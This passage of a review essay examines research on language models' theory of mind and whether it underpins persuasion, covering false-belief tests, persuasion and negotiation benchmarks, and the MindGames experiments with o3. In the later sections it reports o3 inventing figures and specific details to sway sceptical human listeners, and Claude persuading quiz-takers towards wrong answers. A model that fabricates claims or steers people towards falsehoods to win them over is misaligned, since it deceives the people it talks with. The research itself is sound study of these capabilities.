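Kosinski replied that we can't judge how often a model fails from a few chosen failures. He also made his own test much stricter in the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each task has a false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief is true, for instance because she has looked inside the bag. Each task also includes reversed copies of these four stories, with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories comes with two questions, one about the facts and one about the belief, and a model must answer all 16 correctly to solve the task.

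GPT-3.5's score on Kosinski's theory-of-mind test fell from 90% to 60% after he improved the original stories, and to 20% when the model also had to answer the control stories correctly. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, which he compared to the level of six-year-olds.

The new scoring is severe. If a model has the same independent chance $p$ of answering each question correctly, its chance of solving a task is:

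$$P(\text{task solved}) = p^{16}$$

If mistakes were independent, a model that got 98% of the questions right would solve about 72% of the tasks, and one that got 90% right would solve only about 19%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these figures are rough. Still, GPT-4 probably got nearly all the individual questions right, so the comparison with six-year-olds, whose scores come from more lenient tests, may understate its ability.

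The revised study largely supports Ullman's conclusion about GPT-3.5 but suggests that it doesn't carry over to GPT-4. One of the new controls closely matches his story about the trusted friend, and GPT-4 correctly answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time on the popcorn version. Kosinski didn't use transparent containers as controls, arguing that a model might fail those stories because it doesn't understand transparency, much as poor children once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was. That may be true, but it can't explain why GPT-3.5 failed the trusted-friend story.

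### Would people pass?

Ullman assumed that people would find his changes trivial. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave similarly altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Failing such a story is therefore weak evidence that someone has no theory of mind. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did significantly worse than the people, so the difficulty of the stories doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

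In their main study, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, and compared the models with about 50 people per test. Each model took each test 15 times. Four of the tests were publicly available, so the researchers wrote new items for them in case the models had seen the originals.

| Test | What the test-taker must work out | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
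|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where a mistaken person will look | Same as people | Same | Same |
| Irony | Whether a speaker means the opposite of what they say | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | What someone is indirectly asking for | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange stories | Why a character bluffs, lies or misleads someone | Better | Same | Worse |
| Faux pas | That a speaker gave offence without knowing it | Worse | Worse | Better |

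GPT-4's leads on irony and hinting were only just statistically significant. Oddly, the weakest model beat both the human participants and the stronger models on the faux pas test.

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but often said the story didn't give enough information to tell what Lisa knew. Of 349 answers from the two GPT models, only two said that the character did know.

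Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now got every story right, so it could make the inference but didn't state it as a conclusion without proof. They suggest that this caution came from training meant to stop the models making things up.

They also wrote new stories in which the speaker probably didn't know, probably did know, or was equally likely to have known or not. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the story suggested that the speaker knew or gave no indication either way. Its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a habit of assuming the speaker didn't know, which was the right answer every time.

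GPT-4's caution could be a handicap in persuasion. For example, a fundraiser who suspects that a man is short of money has to decide, before she can be sure, whether to mention small gifts.

### Harder questions and newer models

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and finds that most of the work has used false-belief tests. Those tests make models look more capable than broader tests do. On *ToMBench* (2024), which has eight kinds of task, people averaged 85.4% and the best model scored about 10 points lower, even though GPT-4 did better than people on false beliefs.

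Other tests put different demands on the test-taker:

- **Beliefs about beliefs:** Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. A negotiator needs this kind of reasoning to judge what the other side believes she would accept.
- **Indirect speech:** someone says that the room is hot when they want you to open the window.
- **Beliefs inferred from actions:** Sally walks straight to the box, so she probably saw Anne move the marble.
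- **Predicted behaviour:** the test-taker has to say what Sally will do, and not only what she believes.

Early results on theory-of-mind tests were mixed. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews one study in which models got worse with each added layer of beliefs about beliefs, and another in which GPT-4 beat people at six layers. Few people can hold six layers in their heads, so that test may measure memory as much as social understanding. When GPT-4 had to infer beliefs from actions, its answers followed a pattern similar to people's. In another study, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but had trouble working out what action should follow.

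*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, with more than 8,000 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. The Llama 2 models from 2023 got around half of the questions right. By late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got more than 80% right. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and indirect language. Scores on tasks from earlier research were so close to 100% that these tasks no longer distinguish well between good models.

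Some of the new tasks were much harder. The median score on tasks about what another person can perceive was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models therefore tended towards a particular wrong answer rather than guessing, perhaps because they described the scene from their own point of view. Scores were also roughly 15% lower on questions involving false beliefs about beliefs than on those involving simple false beliefs.

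For persuasion by text, the weakness in perception matters less than the scores for desires, which varied a lot. The 22 models averaged about 95% on a task about people with several desires, but only about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, which is about individual tastes. A persuader who assumes everyone likes the same things will choose the wrong selling points. But these averages include the weak models from 2023.

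The CogToM scores may understate the best models' abilities in some ways and overstate them in others. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which may have held them back. But GPT-5.1 wrote many of the items, and the researchers revised or removed some of the items on which its answers differed from the human annotators' answers. This may have favoured GPT-5.1 in particular. Models with high average scores may also still have the old fragility. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from 2026 as further evidence that models perform inconsistently on slightly modified stories.

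### Tests built on persuasion and negotiation

Knowing where Sally will look for a marble is very different from knowing whether someone is about to change their mind. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about 525 persuasive dialogues. In one, Bob wants Alice to tour a botanical garden with him, but she wants to go shopping. He says that the flowers are rare, then talks about the garden's history. Alice becomes curious but still wants to shop, and the next strategy is to suggest going shopping afterwards.

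After each exchange, a model answers questions about both people. Desire questions are about how likely someone is to go along with the proposal. Belief questions are about what each person thinks the other's attitude is. Intention questions are about what someone is trying to do with a particular remark. Two further questions are about which strategy Bob will use next and whether a strategy is effective. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-4o, the strongest of the eight models overall:

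| Question | Guessing | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 50 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Persuader's belief | 25 | 92 | 89 | 84 |
| Persuader's intention | 17 | 78 | 46 | 46 |
| Listener's desire | 33 | 85 | 50 | 69 |
| Listener's belief | 25 | 88 | 80 | 84 |
| Listener's intention | 25 | 95 | 89 | 88 |
| Next strategy | 25 | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| Whether a strategy is effective | 50 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

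The gap on the listener's desire matters most for persuasion. Bob's desire is easy to identify because he wants the same thing throughout, but Alice's changes. The models made most of their mistakes in the middle of the dialogues, when listeners were wavering and a persuader most needs to know whether to press on or try something else.

The models did even worse at following a listener through a whole conversation. People answered every question about the listener's desire correctly in 61% of dialogues, while GPT-4o did so in 19%. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on individual questions but lowered that 19% to 7%.

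When asked about the persuader's intentions, most models were biased towards answering that the persuader was trying to make the other person feel accepted through concessions, promises or benefits. Yu and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from training models to be safe and polite. It might lead a model to misread a hard sell as kindness.

I would not read these scores as a direct measure of how well GPT-4o understands real listeners.

 

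A language model wrote the dialogues, so Alice has no hidden reasons beyond what the text implies. The human scores come from three computer science students. Every listener ends up agreeing or at least considering the proposal, so a model that assumes strategies work may do well on the question about effectiveness. The correct answer to the question about the next strategy is whichever one Bob used, even if another would have worked better.

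*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on conversations between real people, in which two campers divide up packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three items. The model has to identify what each camper wants most, what each thinks the other wants most, and what a remark is meant to achieve, such as building rapport or discovering the other person's preferences.

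Chan and colleagues found that the language models of the time did consistently and significantly worse than people on a theory-of-mind test based on negotiations, even when prompted to reason step by step. In one conversation from the test, a camper says she really needs food but asks for all three packages of firewood. When her partner objects, she gives up some of the food and keeps the firewood. Her partner should now realise that firewood is her real priority. This kind of inference is useful in any negotiation, because what people refuse to give up can reveal their priorities better than what they say they need.

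Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) relabelled most of the PersuasiveToM dialogues in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*. They built a system around Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that draws on experience of similar dialogues and reasons about the listener in stages. It beat GPT-5 by 1.2% on desires, 22.8% on beliefs and 17.0% on strategies. This suggests GPT-5 still had room to improve, especially on beliefs, although a system designed for one dataset may partly be learning how that dataset's annotators apply labels.

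Those labels also depend largely on people's literal words. At the start of a dialogue, a listener is labeled willing if they make only positive remarks, unwilling if they make only negative ones, and hesitant if they make both. By this rule, the man who says he would love to help but it isn't a good month is hesitant. But he may have already decided to say no and be softening the refusal, in which case a model that labeled him hesitant would match the correct label and still misjudge him.

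### Right answers and the way a model reaches them

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of what it means to have a theory of mind. Suppose that a person sees an action $A$ and infers a mental state $M$, while a model sees the same action and infers $M'$:

$$M = f(A), \qquad M' = f'(A)$$

A model can be judged by whether its answers match a person's, $M = M'$, or by whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation, $f = f'$. Most evidence in favour of models shows that they meet the first standard. Most evidence against them, including Ullman's stories, is meant to show that they fail the second.

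Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard. They compare a model that passes familiar tests to a multiplication program that only looks up stored answers. Every time the program fails, someone can add the missing answer, and it will appear to improve without learning to multiply. They call this "training away" a test. A company could train a model on Ullman's stories once they were public, so a newer model's success on them is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues recommend using open models that stay fixed after release.

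Using new stories makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Kosinski's reversed stories would catch this, since the same habit would give the wrong answer when the fork starts in the bedroom. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) still argue that his controls should test other explanations, such as learned associations. They recommend building a case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as scientists do in research on animals.

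Making a test harder to cheat can also make it a worse test of theory of mind. Extra characters and unusual objects require more memory and knowledge of physics. Written stories are also a problem because readers assume that each detail is there for a reason. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what's in a transparent bag, a reader may take this as a hint that she has to rely on the label. A child watching the same scene with dolls wouldn't get that hint.

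It is also unclear how closely a model should resemble a person. Research described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that a mistaken character will look there. Strachan and colleagues point out that false-belief tasks may be easier for a model because it has no viewpoint of its own to suppress. A persuader without this human bias might keep better track of what the listener doesn't know.

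To persuade people, a model needs to judge accurately what they think and feel, including people unfamiliar to it. How it reaches those judgments matters mainly because it helps predict whether they will be accurate for unfamiliar people.

### Watching and taking part

Another criticism applies even to a perfect static test. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that people mostly use theory of mind when interacting with others, often to change their minds. Someone watching Sally only has to predict where she will look, and can do so by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A persuader has to decide what to ask, notice what is missing from the answer and choose what to say next. They designed an interactive persuasion game, MindGames, to test these skills.

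Taking part changes the results even in simpler games. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and 67 people play 150 rounds as an employee choosing whether to work or shirk, while a computer playing the employer simultaneously chose whether to inspect. The computer adapted to the player's habits, so to play well, players had to anticipate how their choices would affect its next move.

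GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points, about the same as the people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, DeepSeek's model 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2, all significantly worse. These three improved a lot when the researchers asked them only to predict the employer's choice and then worked out the best response for them. GPT-4.1 rose to 27.8, level with the people.

But better scores did not always mean better predictions. With this help, DeepSeek's model rose to 25.1 points and Gemini to 22.4, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to score higher, so part of the gain may have come from being harder to predict.

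In the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than the human players. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the players' choices, which provides some of the evidence about computation that Hu and colleagues want. But both games are much simpler than a conversation. Players had two or three moves and saw the result after every round, whereas a persuader can say almost anything and may never find out why a listener said no.

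## Can a model discover what a listener knows and wants, and must it do so to persuade?

Persuaders often start a conversation without knowing what the listener believes or cares about. They can ask, work it out from what the listener says, or use arguments that sway most people. Moore and colleagues designed their game, MindGames, so that only a persuader who finds out about the listener can win consistently. People clearly beat OpenAI's o1-preview and its successor o3 at this game. But when the researchers replaced the programmed listener with real people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders while asking very few questions.

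### Predicting what someone will do, and changing it

A person can predict what someone will do without knowing why. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north car park this morning, but it has moved to the south one. His friend Grace can use the same simple rule that works for Sally and her marble to predict that he will go north. Moore and colleagues call this an associative theory of mind, because it only links things that tend to go together. With a causal theory of mind, Grace would reason that Harold will go north because he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is there.

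The difference matters once Grace wants to send Harold south. Suppose he uses the building's south door only when the truck is in the south car park. The door is then an excellent predictor of where he will go, but telling him to use it would achieve nothing, because he would come out and walk round to the north. If Grace knows that his belief causes him to go where he does, she can tell him to look out of a south-facing window instead.

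Grace could also influence Harold by habit. If he smiles whenever she uses a certain phrase, she may start to use it more often without knowing why it works. Ho and colleagues think that people rely on habit and simple prediction in familiar situations and use causal reasoning mainly in new ones, because causal reasoning takes more effort. A language model could likewise persuade people by repeating the kinds of argument that usually work.

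A causal theory also implies that a persuader must supply both the relevant belief and the relevant desire to make someone act, but need only remove one to stop them. *How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) used this difference to study how adults and children influence others. For example, a donor must want to help and believe that the charity will spend the money well. A rumour about the director's expenses can prevent the donation even if the donor still wants to help just as much.

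### How MindGames works

The persuader in MindGames tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals, such as three policies on language models. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on three things: the safety and control of the models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader sees all nine of these facts, but the listener is missing four.

In the original game the listener is a bot, which likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things. It gives each proposal $p$ a score:

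$$V(p) = \sum_i v_i \, u_{p,i}$$

Here $v_i$ is +1 if the bot likes thing $i$, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. The effect $u_{p,i}$ is +1 for an increase, −1 for a decrease, and 0 if there is no effect or the bot doesn't know of one. The bot chooses the proposal with the highest score. If proposals tie, it keeps whichever of them it preferred first.

In Moore and colleagues' example, the persuader wants the bot to choose A, but the bot starts by preferring C. The bot likes safety, speed and trust. It doesn't know that A and B would both speed up development, that B would increase trust, or that C would reduce safety. The example doesn't specify the other five effects, so the table fills them in with simple values that fit.

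| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Increase (hidden) | No effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect | Increase (hidden) | Increase (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Decrease (hidden) | No effect | Increase | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by disclosing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Disclosing only the fact about A isn't enough, because A would then tie with C and the bot would stay with C. Disclosing everything also fails, because the bot would then choose B. To win, the persuader must always steer the bot away from the proposal that would suit it best if it had all the facts.

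Which facts will persuade the bot depends on its preferences. If it disliked fast development, telling it that A speeds things up would make A less appealing. In one condition, the persuader's screen shows what the bot knows and likes, so the persuader can work out which facts to disclose and win with a single message. In the other, this information is hidden. The persuader has to realise that it is missing, ask the bot what it knows and likes, decide when it has learned enough, and then choose what to disclose.

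The bot answers such questions truthfully but gives no information unless asked. It treats everything the persuader says as true and does not account for what the persuader might be leaving out. GPT-4o classifies each message as a question, a disclosure, both or neither, and the bot gives a scripted reply. Persuaders can send eight messages of up to 300 characters each.

### What guessing would achieve

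With three proposals to choose from, luck might seem to give a persuader a one in three chance. It gives much less than that, because the bot starts with the wrong proposal and would move to another wrong one if it knew everything. Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by disclosing $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some of them:

$$P = (7/9)^n \times [1 - 2 \times (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]$$

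Of the nine facts, two help, two do harm and five make no difference. Each pick has a 7 in 9 chance of avoiding the harmful facts, so $(7/9)^n$ is the chance that neither comes out. The part in brackets is the chance that both helpful facts come out, given that every pick came from the seven harmless ones. The chance of never picking a particular helpful fact is $(6/7)^n$, and the formula subtracts this once for each of the two. That subtracts the cases where both are missing twice, so it adds $(5/7)^n$ back. For six picks:

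$$P = 0.221 \times [1 - 0.793 + 0.133] = 0.221 \times 0.340 \approx 0.075$$

Random disclosure can win at most this 7.5% of games. Two picks would win only 2.5%, because they rarely include both helpful facts, and twelve would win 3.4%, because they usually include a harmful one. The formula is slightly strict, since it counts a game as lost if either harmful fact is disclosed. In the example above, mentioning just one of B's advantages after the two helpful facts would only bring B level with A. For the experiments with the bot, Moore and colleagues compared persuaders with a higher baseline of 10%.

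### Persuading the bot

In 2025, 124 people played about 200 games in each condition. They won 29% of games when the bot's mental state was hidden and 22% when it was shown on the screen. o1-preview won 78% when the mental state was shown, but when it was hidden, the model did significantly worse than people and no better than the 10% baseline. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length before it answers, won around 70% when the mental state was shown, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won at most 20%. All the models did about equally badly when it was hidden. Longer reasoning evidently helped the models work out which facts to disclose, but didn't help them discover the bot's mental state.

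In the 2026 study, Moore and colleagues repeated the test with o3 and compared the results with the same human games. o3 won 65% of games with the information shown, against 22% for people, and 6% with it hidden, against 29% for people. Both differences between o3 and people are statistically significant. The abstract of the first version described models as performing "below chance" in the hidden condition, but 6% is not significantly below the 10% baseline and is about what a persuader would get by disclosing facts at random.

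o3's messages suggest that this is roughly what it was doing. In the hidden condition it asked 4.7 questions per game and disclosed 5.3 facts, whereas people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. With only two useful facts to disclose, o3 usually gave away too much.

In one game, o3 spent its first three messages recommending proposal A because it would speed up development and increase trust. It didn't check whether the bot wanted those things until its fourth message. The bot replied that it disliked both, so o3 had been giving it reasons to reject A. o3 then argued that faster development would bring regulation sooner, and later made up numbers for the size of each effect, but the bot ignored all of this.

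The earlier model, o1-preview, had the same problem with timing. It disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. Moore and colleagues also found that none of the people had won after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models gained almost nothing from continuing the conversation, doing about as well with one message as with eight.

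### Why didn't the models ask?

A model might fail because it doesn't grasp that the listener has its own knowledge and preferences, or it might grasp this but fail to plan a conversation in which it asks first and argues later. To tell which, Moore and colleagues tried several variants of the hidden condition, with 20 games each. Hinting that the persuader might want to ask about the other player's preferences made o1-preview ask more, but didn't make it more successful. It won 60% of games when shown an example of a perfectly played game, and 80% when made to choose on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, about as often as when it could see the bot's mental state.

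These percentages are rough, with only 20 games per variant, but o1-preview could evidently ask useful questions, remember the answers and pick the right facts once asking was one of two options it was given. Its failure therefore looks more like poor planning, or a habit of arguing straight away, than an inability to reason about the bot. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing what to ask is itself part of theory of mind, because a persuader with a good model of the listener would notice the gaps in it. That seems right, but developers can probably correct a missing habit much more easily than a missing ability, so the result is weak evidence about what a model could do with better instructions or training.

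The weaker models, GPT-4o and the Llama models, asked many more questions in the variants, in some cases covering everything they needed to know, but they still didn't win more often.

The human scores are also hard to interpret. Strangely, people did no better when the screen showed them what the bot knew and liked. Some won every game and others never won. Players had to track up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many struggled to read and fully understand the instructions. The game probably measures memory and patience as well as theory of mind, and 29% may be far below what people can do when they understand the task.

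The bot was also unusual in giving no hints about what it wanted. People normally drop such hints, and language models learn from text in which they do, so a persuader that relies on them will do badly against this bot. The classifier, GPT-4o, also missed 8 of the 34 messages that contained a disclosure, according to one of the researchers' human raters, who checked 74 messages from across the 2026 experiments. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that limits on planning, working memory or keeping track of who knows what could also explain o3's failure.

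They nevertheless suspect that o3 has an associative theory of mind but not a causal one. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested for a causal one more directly, though in a 2024 model. GPT-4o had to predict whether a character called Jason would open a nearby box or walk 50 steps to a basket, given which fruit he liked and what he thought each container held. The researchers then rewrote every puzzle as an equivalent one about a film festival, where he could see one film starting in 5 minutes or another starting in 90.

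A model that worked from beliefs, desires and the burden of each action should give matching answers in both settings. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when it had to infer what the character believed, but 0.18 when it had to infer what he liked. Some mismatch is reasonable, because an 85-minute wait is a greater burden than a short walk. It is harder to explain why the inferences about likes hardly matched, and those are the ones a persuader would need to choose an argument.

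### Persuading people

Two further experiments replaced the bot with human listeners. In one, listeners played a role. Like the bot, they received partial information and a set of likes and dislikes, and they earned a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal by those standards. In the other, they used their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey beforehand, and persuaders could also win by changing what a listener cared about. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

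| Listener | Mental state | o3 won | People won | Games, o3 and people | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | About 200 and 202 | Yes |
| Bot | Shown | 65% | 22% | About 200 and 199 | Yes |
| Person, assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43 and 44 | No |
| Person, assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% | 35 and 62 | Yes |
| Person, own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23 and 57 | No |
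| Person, own values | Shown | 94% | 54% | 18 and 48 | Yes |

The first abstract, from February 2026, said that models had outperformed people "across all conditions" of the experiments with human listeners. The discussion in the latest version says that o3 "matched or exceeded" them, which fits the results better. o3 was clearly ahead only when it could see the listener's mental state. When it couldn't, its lead in both experiments could easily have been due to chance.

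Even a draw is surprising after o3's 6% against the bot, especially since it had almost stopped asking questions. These are the average numbers of questions asked and facts disclosed per game:

| Listener | Mental state | o3: questions | o3: facts | People: questions | People: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Bot | Shown | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Person, assigned values | Hidden | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
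| Person, assigned values | Shown | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Person, own values | Hidden | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Person, own values | Shown | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The human persuaders also asked much less, and seem to have questioned the listener closely only when the bot left them no other way to win.

### Did o3 persuade people without understanding them?

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. Their best evidence is that neither o3 nor human persuaders won mainly by picking the right facts, which they tested by checking what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the same facts as the human listeners. When listeners had assigned values that the persuader couldn't see, o3 won 51% of its games and human persuaders won 34%, but the facts they disclosed would have convinced the bot in only 2% of games for each. When listeners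 used their own values, with both conditions combined, o3 won 66% of its games but would have convinced the bot in 12%, and people won 45% but would have convinced it in 4%.

Part of this gap arises because the bot kept its first preference when proposals tied, while a human listener might switch to an equally good proposal that the other player wanted. In the experiment with assigned values, listeners made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games. In another 20% they chose a different proposal that looked equally good on the facts disclosed, and in the remaining 19% they chose something better for themselves than the bot would have. The bot would never have chosen better than the listeners did, so carelessness on their part doesn't explain o3's wins.

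The check also measures understanding narrowly, because it counts only the nine official facts and assumes that the listener's values never change. In one conversation about ocean energy, a listener said that the health of the oceans mattered most to them. o3 answered that proposal B was the listener's "ally" and described the reefs that would grow around its turbines. That reply would not change the bot's scores, even though it was clearly tailored to what this listener cared about.

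o3 didn't have to ask in that conversation, because the listener volunteered the information. Moore and colleagues recognise that this often happened. Persuaders asked human listeners fewer questions than they had asked the bot, but the listeners disclosed about as much. A low number of questions therefore shows that o3 didn't go looking for the listener's wishes. It doesn't show that o3 ignored them when they came up.

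It is less clear what did win people over. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, since it disclosed more facts than human persuaders did in every condition. Their supplementary analysis doesn't support this very well, because the number of different facts a persuader disclosed was not significantly related to success in either experiment. In the experiment with assigned values, persuaders who wrote longer messages did worse, other things being equal, though o3 kept its advantage.

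That analysis leaves out the many claims o3 made beyond the nine facts. The ocean energy scenario specifies only whether each proposal increases or decreases energy production, marine health and the income of coastal communities. o3 invented further details for one listener, saying that proposal B used slow, shielded turbines and frames that act as artificial reefs, and that 2% of its revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The listener asked several sceptical questions, got a confident and specific answer to each, and chose B. Inventing such answers fluently requires some grasp of what the listener is worried about, but no plan for uncovering anything hidden.

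The results with human listeners are also much less reliable than those with the bot. Moore and colleagues discarded every game in which the listener's initial choice didn't match their assigned or estimated values. This removed 182 of 413 games in the experiment with assigned values and 224 of 422 in the one with real values, in addition to the unfinished games. In the latter experiment, it removed 72% of o3's games in the hidden condition and 78% in the other, but only about half of the human persuaders' games.

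Listeners made their initial choice before they saw any messages, so the persuaders can't have caused this imbalance. But the imbalance leaves a small and unusual group of games. The 94% in the table is 17 wins out of 18, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 74% to 99%. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests because one listener could play up to five games, so the results may not be independent.

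When the discarded games are included, o3's lead over people in the hidden condition with real values becomes significant, while the benefit o3 got from seeing the listener's mental state stops being significant. These results are not conclusive, because some of the listeners in those games may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start. o3's lead when it could see the listener's mental state is more robust. With real values, that lead narrowly misses significance after a correction for multiple tests when the discarded games are left out, and it is clearly significant when they are included.

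Neither experiment had a control group of listeners who chatted about something else, so nobody knows how many would have changed their choice anyway. The 7.5% baseline applies to the bot and is a poor guide to people. The human persuaders were also ordinary online participants, and most listeners probably had no strong views on mining the Moon or the other topics. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can match ordinary people at persuasion without first working out what a listener knows and wants. They don't test whether it could match experts this way, or win over someone with a firmly held view. Moore and colleagues expect that people might do better than o3 with listeners who think carefully about each argument, but they haven't tested this.

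Even if a language model can persuade without understanding its listener well, a better understanding may still help. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) prompted a small model to think of possible objections to its claim and trained a second component to predict how far the listener agreed with each. The resulting persuader outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4o, by 39.4% in relative terms. However, its listeners were other language models, which may respond to tailored arguments more predictably than people do.

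### Newer models

o3 came out in April 2025, and Moore and colleagues tested nothing newer. The closest test of later models is by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, who asked models to create beliefs through actions instead of talk. To make Sally believe wrongly that her marble is still in the basket, for example, a model has to send her out of the room before it moves the marble. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several goals at once.

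GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks that required at least one false belief and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48%, not significantly different from the human result, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about a third each. Slater and colleagues also gave the models ordinary comprehension questions about matching stories. GPT-5 completed 74 of the 440 false-belief tasks despite getting at least one of the matching questions wrong, so the questions alone would have missed some of what it could do.

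GPT-5 can clearly plan several steps ahead to change what someone believes. But in this task the characters went wherever the model sent them, and it always had full information about what they had seen. It had no reason to ask them anything, and they had no preferences to discover. The task is therefore closer to the MindGames condition that displays the bot's mental state, in which o1-preview and o3 already did well.

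Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can keep track of what a partner doesn't know. Two copies of a model each take on a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose a baker and an astronomer see "oven", "telescope", "temperature" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "temperature" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows, the baker should pick "telescope", since the astronomer has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, "house" is the safest choice.

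Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. It struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless prompted to think about what its partner knew. Most of the 13 smaller models succeeded only 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. Players often failed because they assumed their partner shared their private knowledge. A persuader who makes this mistake will leave out a fact that the listener doesn't know.

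Negotiation is closer to persuasion, and the results are less encouraging. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that models often identified their partner's priorities early but didn't reliably use them to trade concessions. Giving a model information about its partner's preferences slightly improved the two sides' combined outcome but didn't reliably benefit that model. o3 made much better use of such information in MindGames, perhaps because the game has a fixed answer that a model can calculate in one go. In a negotiation, the value of a concession depends on what the other side offers in return.

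*Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 simulated negotiations in which the researchers knew each side's true preferences. The models almost always reached an agreement but wasted 20.5% of the value they could have shared. In 76.6% of deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. They were better at predicting what their partner claimed to believe than at working out what the partner actually wanted. When the researchers changed what a model stood to gain but kept its partner's words and actions the same, the model's estimate of the partner's preferences still changed.

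## Do language models out-persuade expert humans, and why?

Moore and colleagues compared o3 with human persuaders who were ordinary online participants. Out-persuading people is more impressive if they have good reason to try hard, and more impressive still if they persuade for a living. Two research teams have run these harder comparisons.

### Paid amateurs and a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 354 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a human persuader, another 354 while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 alone. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader had to argue for one of them, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz-taker chose the answer they were arguing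 for.

Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was much larger when arguing for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). This may be partly because people who took the quiz without a persuader got 70% of the questions right, which left less room to improve their answers than to worsen them.

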